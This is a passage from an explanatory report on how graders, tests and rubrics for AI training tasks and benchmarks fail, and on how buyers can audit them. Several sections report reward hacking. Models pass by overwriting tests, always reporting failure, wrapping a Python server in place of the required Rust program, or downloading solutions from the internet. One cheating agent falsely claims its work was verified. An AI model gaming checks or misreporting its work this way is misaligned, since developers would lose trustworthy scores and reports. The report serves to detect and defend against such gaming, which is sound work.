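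Fixing a grader also corrects more results than fixing a label. After adding the list 1, 2, 3, 4 to the median tests, the developer can rescore every saved attempt, and the tests will reject the faulty program from then on. If workers have confused dark blue with black in 500 photographs, someone has to look at those photographs again.

Machine testing can also find weak graders early. Before training, Zhang had each model write 16 programs per task and ran them through both sets of tests. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 for the main model. Gabor and colleagues also found an AI judge highly effective at spotting unambiguous reward hacking.

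These methods work best when the developer has something trustworthy to compare the grader with, such as a correct program or a larger set of tests, though Zhang found that the larger set can also be wrong. For advice, analysis or advertising copy, there is no correct program to run. A developer can grade thousands of answers on the paracetamol item and confirm that the judge is consistent, but someone who knows about the drug still has to decide which verdicts are right.

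## What audits of tests and rubrics have found

Vendors and AI developers rarely disclose the tasks they buy and sell, so the best public evidence on grader quality comes from benchmarks, the published sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks have tests, answer keys and rubrics similar to the ones vendors sell, and outsiders can examine them.

### More tests for the same problems

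In an early audit, *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with about ten tests each. They had ChatGPT write about 30 varied inputs for each problem, then used software to alter these and make many more, which brought the total to an average of 764 tests per problem. A model's program failed if its output differed from a reference solution's. With the added tests, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2% and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two other models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT moved ahead of it.

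The original reference solutions also had 18 defects (11% of the problems). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs and three were too slow. One solution treated 31 December 1999 as an invalid date, and none of the original tests caught the error. Liu and colleagues found that about 16 well-chosen tests per problem lowered pass rates almost as much as 764 did, so the number of tests is a poor guide to their quality.

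### SWE-bench, checked and rechecked

SWE-bench has 2,294 larger tasks, taken from 12 real Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the project's code, and writes a patch (a change to that code). The grader then runs tests the model has not seen. The project's developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, not every other way of fixing the bug.

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers per task. They flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague instructions. One test required a warning whose exact wording was not in the bug report. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

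One reviewer's objection was enough to remove a task, and OpenAI acknowledged that this probably removed some good ones. If three reviewers each wrongly object to 20% of good tasks, and their mistakes are independent, together they will remove 49% of the good tasks. The 68.3% may therefore overstate how many tasks were bad.

Even this strict filter missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details, such as a function name, that the description did not give. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the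 description did not mention.

At least 16.4% of the benchmark was faulty, even though three people had approved every task. That figure assumes the other 362 tasks were all sound. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of these faults and partly because some of the tasks had appeared in models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the model recalled from a project's release notes. A model can therefore pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original fix.

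#### Wrong patches that passed

Two studies in 2025 looked for the opposite fault, tests that accept wrong patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests. An AI model wrote extra tests at an average cost of $1.60 per task, and two researchers reviewed cases where a patch and the reference solution gave different results. They found that 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had too few tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong. The original test for one SWE-bench task covered data missing from two columns at once, but not data missing from only one of them.

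Yu and colleagues also found that the software for reading test results had misread the names of some tests in 271 of the 500 tasks. Correcting this fault exposed only 79 more wrong patches.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on all 877 passing patches from three coding agents, and 68 of the patches failed.

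They then had an AI model write tests to find differences between each patch and the reference solution. The tests showed differences in 260 patches, but a patch can differ from the reference and still be right. They inspected 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%.

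### Why the audits disagree

A more thorough search finds more weak tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an automated attacker looked for wrong patches that would pass the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks with one attempt each, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts.

| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
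| OpenAI, 2026 | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | Faulty tests or descriptions | 59.4% of the 138 tasks |
| Yu and colleagues | Patches that had passed | Tasks with too few tests | 5.2% of all 500 tasks |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 patches that had passed | Wrong patches | About 11% of the patches |
| Attack study cited by Gupta and Joshi | A sample of tasks | Tasks where the attacker got a wrong patch accepted | 28.5% of the sample |

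These results are compatible, because the audits checked different places for different faults. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 have graders that reject right answers, 100 have graders that accept wrong ones, and 800 are sound. A model fails all of the first 100 and 200 of the sound ones. An audit of those 300 failures would find that a third have graders that reject right answers, although the share in the whole benchmark is 10%. It would find none of the graders that accept wrong answers, because the model passed those tasks.

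This bias grows as models improve. If a better model fails only 50 of the sound tasks, two-thirds of its failures will be unfair, even though the benchmark has not changed. OpenAI's 59.4% therefore depends partly on how good o3 was and is not an estimate for all 500 tasks.

Finding false accepts requires searching outputs that passed, so Yu and colleagues could not examine tasks that no agent had passed, and they could find only the mistakes that existing agents had made. The attacker's 28.5% is probably a better guide to what could go wrong in training.

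METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows how this choice can affect a result. For its main analysis, METR, a research group that tests AI models, asked software project maintainers to review only patches that had passed the tests, and assumed they would have rejected the rest. METR considered this fairly reasonable, but OpenAI had just reported 82 faulty tasks, mostly with tests that reject good work. METR's standard was also stricter because a maintainer may refuse a patch that fixes the bug but is badly written.

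What counts as a defect can change during even a careful audit. In Zhang's study of weak tests in training, about 48% of the apparent false accepts were actually wrong programs, but earlier versions of the judging rules had put the share at 68.8% and then 59.9%.

Checking a random sample of tasks avoids the bias that comes from choosing only passes or failures. *ProbeAgent* (2026) drew 20 of its own test environments at random and checked them by hand. Six had a wrong expected answer or an unclear output format, including one with a wrong answer. Because the sample is so small, this result is consistent with a true share anywhere from 12% to 54%.

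### The benchmarks meant to replace it

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro when it gave up on SWE-bench Verified, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks after reviewing their instructions, tests and earlier attempts by models. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the total could be higher.

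The two reviews differed most on tests that checked too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Using AI agents made the audit cheaper, but they may have missed some of the faults that matter most for training.

Some tests required the wrong answer. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a task about an operator called "is not one of". The value 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the test requires "false". The project's developers had made that mistake and later fixed it, but the benchmark kept the old test, so a program can pass only by copying the mistake.

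Datacurve, which sells coding data to AI developers, also criticised SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the trials it reviewed. Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for faults.

DeepSWE has faults too. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) removed one piece of code at a time from DeepSWE's reference solutions. On 36 of the 106 tasks they could test, at least one incomplete solution still got full marks. Some of the removed code may not have affected how the program worked, so 36 could be too high. The researchers, some of whom work for ByteDance, nevertheless called DeepSWE's hand-written graders the strongest official ones they examined.

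### Full marks for doing nothing

Agent benchmarks give a model a job, such as changing an airline booking, and then usually check the result. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to ten popular ones. They examined whether completing a task required the intended skill, and whether a pass meant that the model had completed the task. Seven of the ten benchmarks had faults on the first point, and seven on the second. Because these counts don't show how many tasks were faulty, the researchers also measured how much particular faults changed the scores.

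τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the bookings unchanged. An agent that did nothing at all therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could replace the test files with a test that always passes and score 100%.

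Graders can also stop working without anyone changing them. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks broke because the websites they used had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested a newer version, τ²-bench, with answers whose quality they already knew. The reference solution and harmless variations on it should pass, while doing nothing, leaving out a step or slightly changing a value should fail. Only 89 of the 146 tasks graded all of these correctly. Another 33 accepted at least one slightly wrong answer, and on average they rejected 53% of such answers. On 23 tasks, doing nothing earned full marks.

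They also audited Agents' Last Exam, where each task has its own grading program. An AI model read the programs for 82 tasks and reported 723 suspected faults. A second model tried to refute each one, which left 158. The researchers tested 70 of these by running examples through the real graders, confirming 36 and refuting two. Nearly all the rest were inconclusive because the reference solution did not get full marks in their set-up. In total, 27 tasks had a confirmed fault. The count rises to 62 if it includes faults not confirmed by running the grader. One grader accepted a medical survival analysis in which random numbers had replaced the survival times.

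Of the 158 faults that remained after the second model's review, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI mostly found graders that were too strict. The benchmarks differ, and so do the search methods, since OpenAI started with tasks that a model had failed.

Dividing by the total number of tasks can also understate the fault rate. Zhang, Bai and colleagues report faults in six of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, or 9%. But they could test only 33, because the others did not run properly in their set-up, so the rate among tested tasks was 18%.

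### Answer keys written by experts

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from experts in many fields (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search research papers, had biologists and chemists check the text-only questions in their fields. They found that 29% of the answers, give or take 3.7 percentage points, conflicted directly with published research (quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*).

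According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, experts spent only a few minutes on each question when the exam was made and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse blamed the exam's incentives. Contributors had to write questions that leading models got wrong, a filter that also lets in questions with wrong answer keys. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

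The exam's makers responded with their own review, which found that experts disagreed with the answers to about 18% of a health-focused set of questions. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed, which they said was close to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from the rule for counting disagreements. Published papers can also be wrong, so a conflict with the literature doesn't always mean the answer key is at fault. But even 18% is a high rate of disputed answers for questions meant to measure expert knowledge.

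### Rubrics and AI judges

Experts who share a rubric can agree closely. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders scored financial models built by AI, and their scores correlated at 0.986 with one another and 0.965 with a lead expert's. An AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.627 with the rubric and 0.204 without it. This comparison may overstate the rubric's benefit, because someone without financial expertise wrote the no-rubric prompt. Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias, so a judge that gave every answer 20 points too many could still correlate perfectly with the experts.

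Close agreement shows that graders read a rubric the same way, but a different rubric might have led them all to a different score. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three trained graders wrote their own rubrics for questions about business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two differed by an average of 3.6. On one case, the graders' scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The graders still found the automatic scores acceptable or mainly acceptable 96% of the time. But accepting a score that looks reasonable is easier than arriving at it independently, and only ten sets of answers went to all three graders.

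Poor criteria can mislead people as well as models, so a vendor can't make up for a poor rubric by paying experts to apply it carefully. In *RubricBench* (2026), people used rubrics to choose the better of two answers. They were right 92% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, when guessing would give 50%. With the same change in rubrics, Gemini's accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54%. The rubrics written by people came with the dataset, which may have given them an advantage, but the drop is large.

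AI judges can also be inconsistent. MCP-Atlas uses one AI judge for all 500 of its tasks. When Zhang, Bai and colleagues had it score identical answers twice, it changed its verdict on 72 tasks. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks. Its instructions allowed numbers to be up to 5% off, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

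Other judges are more consistent. The judges in *ProbeAgent* gave the same score every time across 225 repeats on 72 environments. But those repeats all used reference solutions, which are probably easier to judge than partly correct answers.

### What buyers of private tasks can infer

There seems to be no public audit of a batch of tasks or rubrics that a vendor sold to an AI developer. Research on generated training tasks comes closer than most benchmarks do. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) audited 720 web tasks from each of several construction methods. In unrepaired environments, the internal checker marked 12.4% of tasks as feasible although both a separate checker and the authors judged them infeasible. Repairing the environments reduced this to 2.3%, though the authors were testing their own repair method. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*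 (2026) cites an audit in which leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks set in a computer terminal.

Privately sold tasks could be better than the ones in these audits. A vendor can write tests to accept every valid solution, whereas SWE-bench's tests were originally written for another purpose. The buyer can refuse bad batches, and the answers are less likely to have appeared in models' training data. OpenAI now favours privately written tasks for its evaluations and cites GDPval as an example, where experts in each field write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers.

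Private batches could also be worse, because fewer people check them. Outsiders found many of the faults in SWE-bench by studying hundreds of patches that other teams had made public. A private batch may get no outside review, and a vendor has little reason to publish the faults it finds.

A buyer therefore can't use a percentage from a public benchmark as an estimate of a vendor's defect rate. But these audits give buyers good reason not to rely on expert approval alone, since the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified had all passed three reviewers. A buyer could estimate the defect rate of a particular batch by checking a random sample. If careful reviewers found ten faulty graders among 100 randomly chosen tasks, the true share in a large batch would probably be between 5% and 18%.

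That estimate would cover only faults the reviewers could recognise, and it could become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI grader that worked without reference answers. It rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% when the answers came from a stronger model. A developer that audited its graders on answers from an older model would need to test them again on answers from the model it plans to train.

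## Which labelling checks carry over to tasks and graders

A buyer can estimate how many graders in a batch are faulty by auditing a random sample, but still has to find the faults in the graders outside the sample. Nearly every check that requesters used on labels has a counterpart that helps find them. Some of these counterparts work better on graders than the original checks did on labels, because a buyer can run a grader thousands of times, while others are supported by little more than a sensible argument.

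### Solutions of known quality

A buyer can test a grader by running it on solutions of known quality, much as gold questions test a worker. At a minimum, the task's reference solution should pass and an empty answer should fail. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) confirmed both results for all 642 tasks in Scale AI's repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

A buyer should also test the grader with lazy answers, the equivalent of a worker who clicks "black" for every car. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on 147 sets of tasks. In one set, the model had to write graphics software, and 93% of the visible test cases for one function expected it to report a failure. The three best attempts scored between 0.71 and 0.76, mostly by always reporting failure, while the best honest attempt scored 0.37. One of the team's remedies was to check that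 a program scores about zero if it always passes, always fails or always gives the same answer.

New tests need the same check before anyone adds them to a grader. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had an AI model write tests to close gaps in SWE-bench Verified's graders. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the reference solution. Having another model review the tests was a poor substitute for running them. When it predicted that a test would block a known wrong patch, it was right in 31 of the 61 cases that Rajan could settle by running the test.

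Passing a reference solution through a grader shows only that the grader accepts one way of doing the task. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to repair the graders for KernelBench, where models write fast code for graphics chips. The repaired graders accepted the reference solution but blocked a standard function that the task's instructions demonstrated. The pass rate for one model's honest solutions fell from 98% to zero, and the researchers had to loosen the repairs.

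Reference solutions can also stop working when a website or software package the task depends on changes. The correct label for a photograph of a blue car doesn't change in this way. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and in 43% of those 28, something the task depended on had changed. Regularly rerunning the reference solution catches many of these changes.

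Rubrics for advice or analysis have no reference program, so the buyer needs trusted judges to decide which answers are good. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared AI graders with an independent panel of judges. A cheap grader agreed with the panel 76–82% of the time and a more expensive one 92%. When the researchers trained a model against the cheap grader, the grader's scores rose sharply but the panel's rose much less. The more expensive grader reduced this gap but did not eliminate it.

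### Testing graders with deliberate faults

Mutation testing produces known bad solutions in bulk. Software creates each "mutant" by making one small change to a correct program, then runs the grader on it. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the grader rejects. The table shows four mutants of a correct median program and what each prints for the three test lists used earlier.

| Change to the correct program | 3, 1, 2 (median 2) | 5 (median 5) | 7, 1, 4, 9, 2 (median 4) | Result |
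|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not sort the list | 1 | 5 | 4 | Caught |
| Prints the largest number | 3 | 5 | 9 | Caught |
| Never averages the two middle numbers | 2 | 5 | 4 | Missed |
| Sorts from largest to smallest | 2 | 5 | 4 | Passes, and is correct |

The tests catch two of the three faulty programs. The other passes because no test uses an even-length list, which shows the buyer what to add. The last mutant isn't faulty, because the median is the same in either direction. No automatic method can recognise every harmless mutant, although *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes their share as typically negligible.

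Mutation testing is useful only if graders that catch artificial faults also catch real ones. Its supporters rely on the coupling effect, the idea that tests catching simple faults will probably also catch complex ones (*Mutation Analysis*, 2022).

In 2014 Just and colleagues tested whether catching mutants correlates with catching real faults, taking into account how much of the code each set of tests ran. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) summarises the research as showing that it does, and that mutation is a stronger measure than the amount of code tested. But after the 2014 study, Papadakis and colleagues found that the correlation largely disappeared when they compared sets with the same number of tests.

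Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, repeated the comparison with about 101,000 tests written by 11 AI models, using real bugs from Java projects. When the tests were written from correct code, models with higher average mutation scores also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Among test sets written by the same model, the correlation was weak. Mutation scores therefore seem better suited to comparing authors or vendors than to choosing between two graders by the same author. Extending this result from AI models to human authors is an inference without direct evidence.

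Buyers can apply the same idea to a finished output, such as a table of scientific results. Rajan took the reference outputs for 40 scientific tasks and corrupted them in 780 ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks even when other values were missing. AI agents trying to cheat had missed all five faults because they were looking for shortcuts rather than small errors a grader would overlook.

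### Independent solving instead of repeated labels

For a task, the closest equivalent of redundant labelling is to have someone solve it from the instructions alone, without seeing the reference solution or the tests. If a correct solution fails, the grader or the instructions are at fault. One such failure proves this however many other solutions pass, so a majority vote is unnecessary, but someone has to confirm that the rejected solution is correct.

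Independent solving is a good way to find requirements that the author forgot to state. One task in SWE-Bench Pro involved listing the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the tests required "Sample", but the instructions did not say to remove the ".app" ending from "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added the missing detail. Afterwards, all five systems they compared solved it.

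Dan and colleagues accepted a change to a task's instructions only after an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program that passed the hidden tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 suspect tasks. The team repaired 68, discarded 89 and left 43 unchanged. At the $120 an hour that recruiters have advertised for software engineers, those hours would cost about $48,500, or $240 per suspect task. That is expensive for a simple coding task but modest for one that took a specialist several days to build.

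AI reviewers cost less but make more mistakes. Buchanan and colleagues' system flagged 71.4% of the tasks that Terminal-Bench's maintainers eventually repaired, and 57.1% of the tasks it flagged were among those repaired. These figures imply that it flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that needed repair. They probably overstate its accuracy, because its results had helped determine which tasks were repaired. Two leading AI reviewers also agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.80), but Buchanan and colleagues caution that this agreement shows only that the reviewers were consistent and doesn't show that they were correct.

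### Estimating how many defects remain

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 defects in a batch of graders, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12. If this reviewer also found half of all the defects, there must be 20:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the reviewers found 16 different defects, so about four remain unseen. This estimate uses capture–recapture, the fish-counting method mentioned earlier. According to *capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, engineers began using it for software inspections in 1992.

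The calculation assumes that a defect found by one reviewer is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, reviewers tend to notice the same obvious defects and overlook the same subtle ones, so their findings overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out any defect that neither reviewer can recognise, like the wrong drug doses in the earlier example.

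Capture–recapture estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between two reviews. The estimate is too high when the reviewers look for different things, because they find fewer of the same defects. Dan and colleagues used one AI audit that compared instructions with tests and another that examined failed attempts. The audits flagged 161 and 54 tasks, with 15 in common. Capture–recapture would put the total at about 580 of the 731 tasks, but many faults could be detected by only one of the audits, and some flags were wrong.

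The estimate is also very sensitive to chance when there are only two reviewers. If they had found seven defects in common instead of six, the estimated number of unseen defects would be about two. If they had found five in common, it would be seven. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested the method on real inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. A buyer with two or three reviewers should therefore treat the result as a rough minimum.

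The buyer could also plant known defects in the batch before review. If reviewers find half of the planted defects and eight real ones, there are probably about 16 real ones in total. This estimate will also be too low if the real defects are harder to spot than the planted ones. Using this method to judge reviewers of purchased tasks is reasonable, but the case for it rests on reasoning, not on published trials.

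### Defect records instead of approval ratings

A buyer could replace approval ratings with a private record of the defects its own tests find in each author's work. This avoids the main cause of reputation inflation, because nobody has to decide whether to be kind to the author. The record should include the type of each defect, because someone who writes vague instructions needs different help from someone whose graders accept wrong answers.

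Zarov and colleagues' account comes close to such a record for suppliers, though it covers public datasets rather than individual authors. The team made 305 fixes in 114 collections of tasks and named some of the sources. In one set of 2,698 coding tasks, 519 still contained the finished solution. Another set lacked the reference programs that 982 of its tasks needed. A developer choosing between suppliers could learn more from a list like this than from an average rating.

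A record like this needs plenty of data. If an author has submitted 20 tasks and two had defects, the author's true defect rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. The buyer also has to confirm each defect before counting it. In Dan and colleagues' review, the flags on 45 of the 200 suspect tasks were wrong. Authors who take on harder tasks, or whose work is tested more thoroughly, will have more recorded defects even if they are just as careful as others.

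No public study seems to have tested whether an author's past defects predict future ones, so this transfer rests on reasoning alone.

### Whether it matters who wrote the task

Identity and AI-use checks should matter less for tasks than for labels, because the buyer can test a finished task. A preference rating is worthless if a chatbot produced it, but a good median test is equally useful whether an engineer, someone using a rented account or a chatbot wrote it.

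But the buyer can find only the faults that its tests and reviewers can reveal. Zhao and colleagues describe a program that should treat the text "abc" as equal to the same text stored in another format. A faulty version treated them as different. A model wrote tests from that version as if this were intended, so its test required the wrong answer. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) also found that a substantial fraction of AI-written tests required the faulty behaviour they should have caught.

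The same could happen with a rubric. Suppose a chatbot writes a rubric with the wrong dose of a drug, the same chatbot reviews it, and the model in training gives the same wrong dose. The reference answer still passes and an empty answer still fails, so neither check reveals the error, and the model earns full marks for dangerous advice. A pharmacist might notice the error at once. A buyer should therefore ask which models an author used and make sure at least one check comes from a different source. This advice also rests mainly on reasoning, since no study here traced a shared mistake from author to reviewer to trained model.

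Identity still matters when the buyer is paying for expertise that it cannot easily test, or when a leaked task would lose its value.

### Searching for undeserved passes

A buyer can test a grader by paying people or running AI agents to look for ways to pass without doing the task. Labels don't need this kind of test, though a wrong label still harms the data.

Zhong and colleagues' agents found undeserved passes on 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), published four months later, reports them on 47. Results depend heavily on the attacker. Rajan attacked the same 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks with two Claude models. On 22% of tasks, the grader accepted a patch from the older model that behaved differently from the reference solution. For the newer model, the rate was 58%. Both models could see part of the reference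 solution. Without it, the newer model's rate was 32%, which is a better guide to what a model might do in training.

A buyer who pays a bounty for exploits needs to check that each one passes the grader without solving the task. When Rajan's attacker could not see the reference solution, 31% of its supposed exploits were the correct fix. Without this check, the bounty would also reward people for solving the task.

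AI attacks are cheap and can find faults that careful people miss. Three rounds with the newer model, including the checks on its patches, cost about $14 in model fees, or roughly 30 cents per task. After Dan and colleagues' 404 hours of review, Rajan still found exploits on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired benchmark. One of these tasks was to add a security option that rejected unsafe arguments, and a patch passed by rejecting only the two arguments in the tests.

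Repairing a grader to block exploits can make it too strict. Zhong and colleagues used one agent to attack the grader, another to repair it, and a third to confirm that an honest solution still passed. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, this reduced a stronger model's success rate at cheating from 39.2% to 16.7%, but the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%.

The trade may still be worthwhile. In the earlier example of a model that solves a task in 2% of attempts and exploits the grader in 1%, exploits account for a third of the rewards. If each rate fell by the same proportion as it did in Zhong and colleagues' test, that share would drop to about a fifth.

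*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports running a "hack agent" on its training tasks, fixing the exploits it found and repeating the process until it found no more. That is encouraging, but it shows only that one attacker could find nothing further. Zhong and colleagues argue that an attacker similar to the model in training will tend to find the same exploits as that model, so here the similarity helps the buyer. Their repairs worked less well against attacks devised by people, whose success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. Paying people to find unusual exploits may therefore be worth the money, although there is no good public measure of the cost per defect.

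### Reading transcripts during training

A transcript records what a model did during an attempt, including the files it read and the commands it ran. Zarov and colleagues audited transcripts every one to three days during training, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. Software searched for signs such as a model trying to read the grader's files, and for many attempts with exactly the same score. The team then rebuilt the work from the three best sessions in each set of tasks to see what that work actually did.

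These audits found faults that inspecting the graders had missed. In one task, the model had to write a database server in the programming language Rust, but its Rust program just started a server written in Python. In another set of tasks, after the team removed old project files that contained the solutions, the model downloaded the solution from the internet in 24 of the next 66 sessions the team examined. Those 24 sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others.

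Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, also found that blocking one route to a solution could leave another open, so they recommend repeating the old exploit after a repair and then running new attempts. Their AI judges examined 3,810 passing transcripts. Two of the researchers labelled 39 of these by hand and agreed on 31, and the AI judges gave the same verdict on all 31. However, that comparison leaves out the eight transcripts on which the researchers disagreed.

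Different methods can give very different estimates of how many passes are wrong. *TestJack* (2026) writes new tests for each passing attempt and uses a test only if the reference solution passes it. According to Rajan, it rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. Rajan checked 1,344 passing DeepSWE patches and confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong. The two audits covered different attempts, and Rajan counted a patch only if three AI reviews found it wrong, so 0.9% is a minimum.

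Rajan also checked 873 successful attempts from the data used to train an open coding agent, and an AI review judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Writing and running the comparisons cost about $46 in model fees, or five cents per attempt. At that price, a developer could afford to check many of the attempts it rewards.

A developer that can make only a few careful checks should start with tasks that models rarely pass, where exploits can make up a large share of the rewards. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this on small models that were already cheating in about a quarter of attempts. On programming problems, checking the rarely passed tasks first reduced cheating to nearly zero within about ten training steps. Checking groups of attempts in random order took about twice as many checks and left cheating at 36–52%. Starting with the rarely passed tasks had this advantage only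 when the developer penalised detected exploits instead of just cancelling their reward.

Vendors can do some of this work before delivery. Centific, which sells training tasks, describes running an honest agent and a cheating agent on its own products. On a job checking prices against contracts, the honest agent used its tools 75 times. The cheating agent never used them and wrote that everything had been done and verified. Centific lists this among the failures its audits caught, in a post that also promotes its services. Other vendors may be less thorough. The introduction to Wright's *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)* (2026) lists the big labs' complaints about vendors, and the first is that vendors don't read transcripts.

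Whoever reads the transcripts can miss things too. To measure how often models cheat, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds weaknesses to tasks so that software can record with certainty when a model exploits one. A buyer could also use those records to measure how many exploits a transcript reader misses, much as a requester tests a worker with gold questions, though this use is so far only a suggestion.
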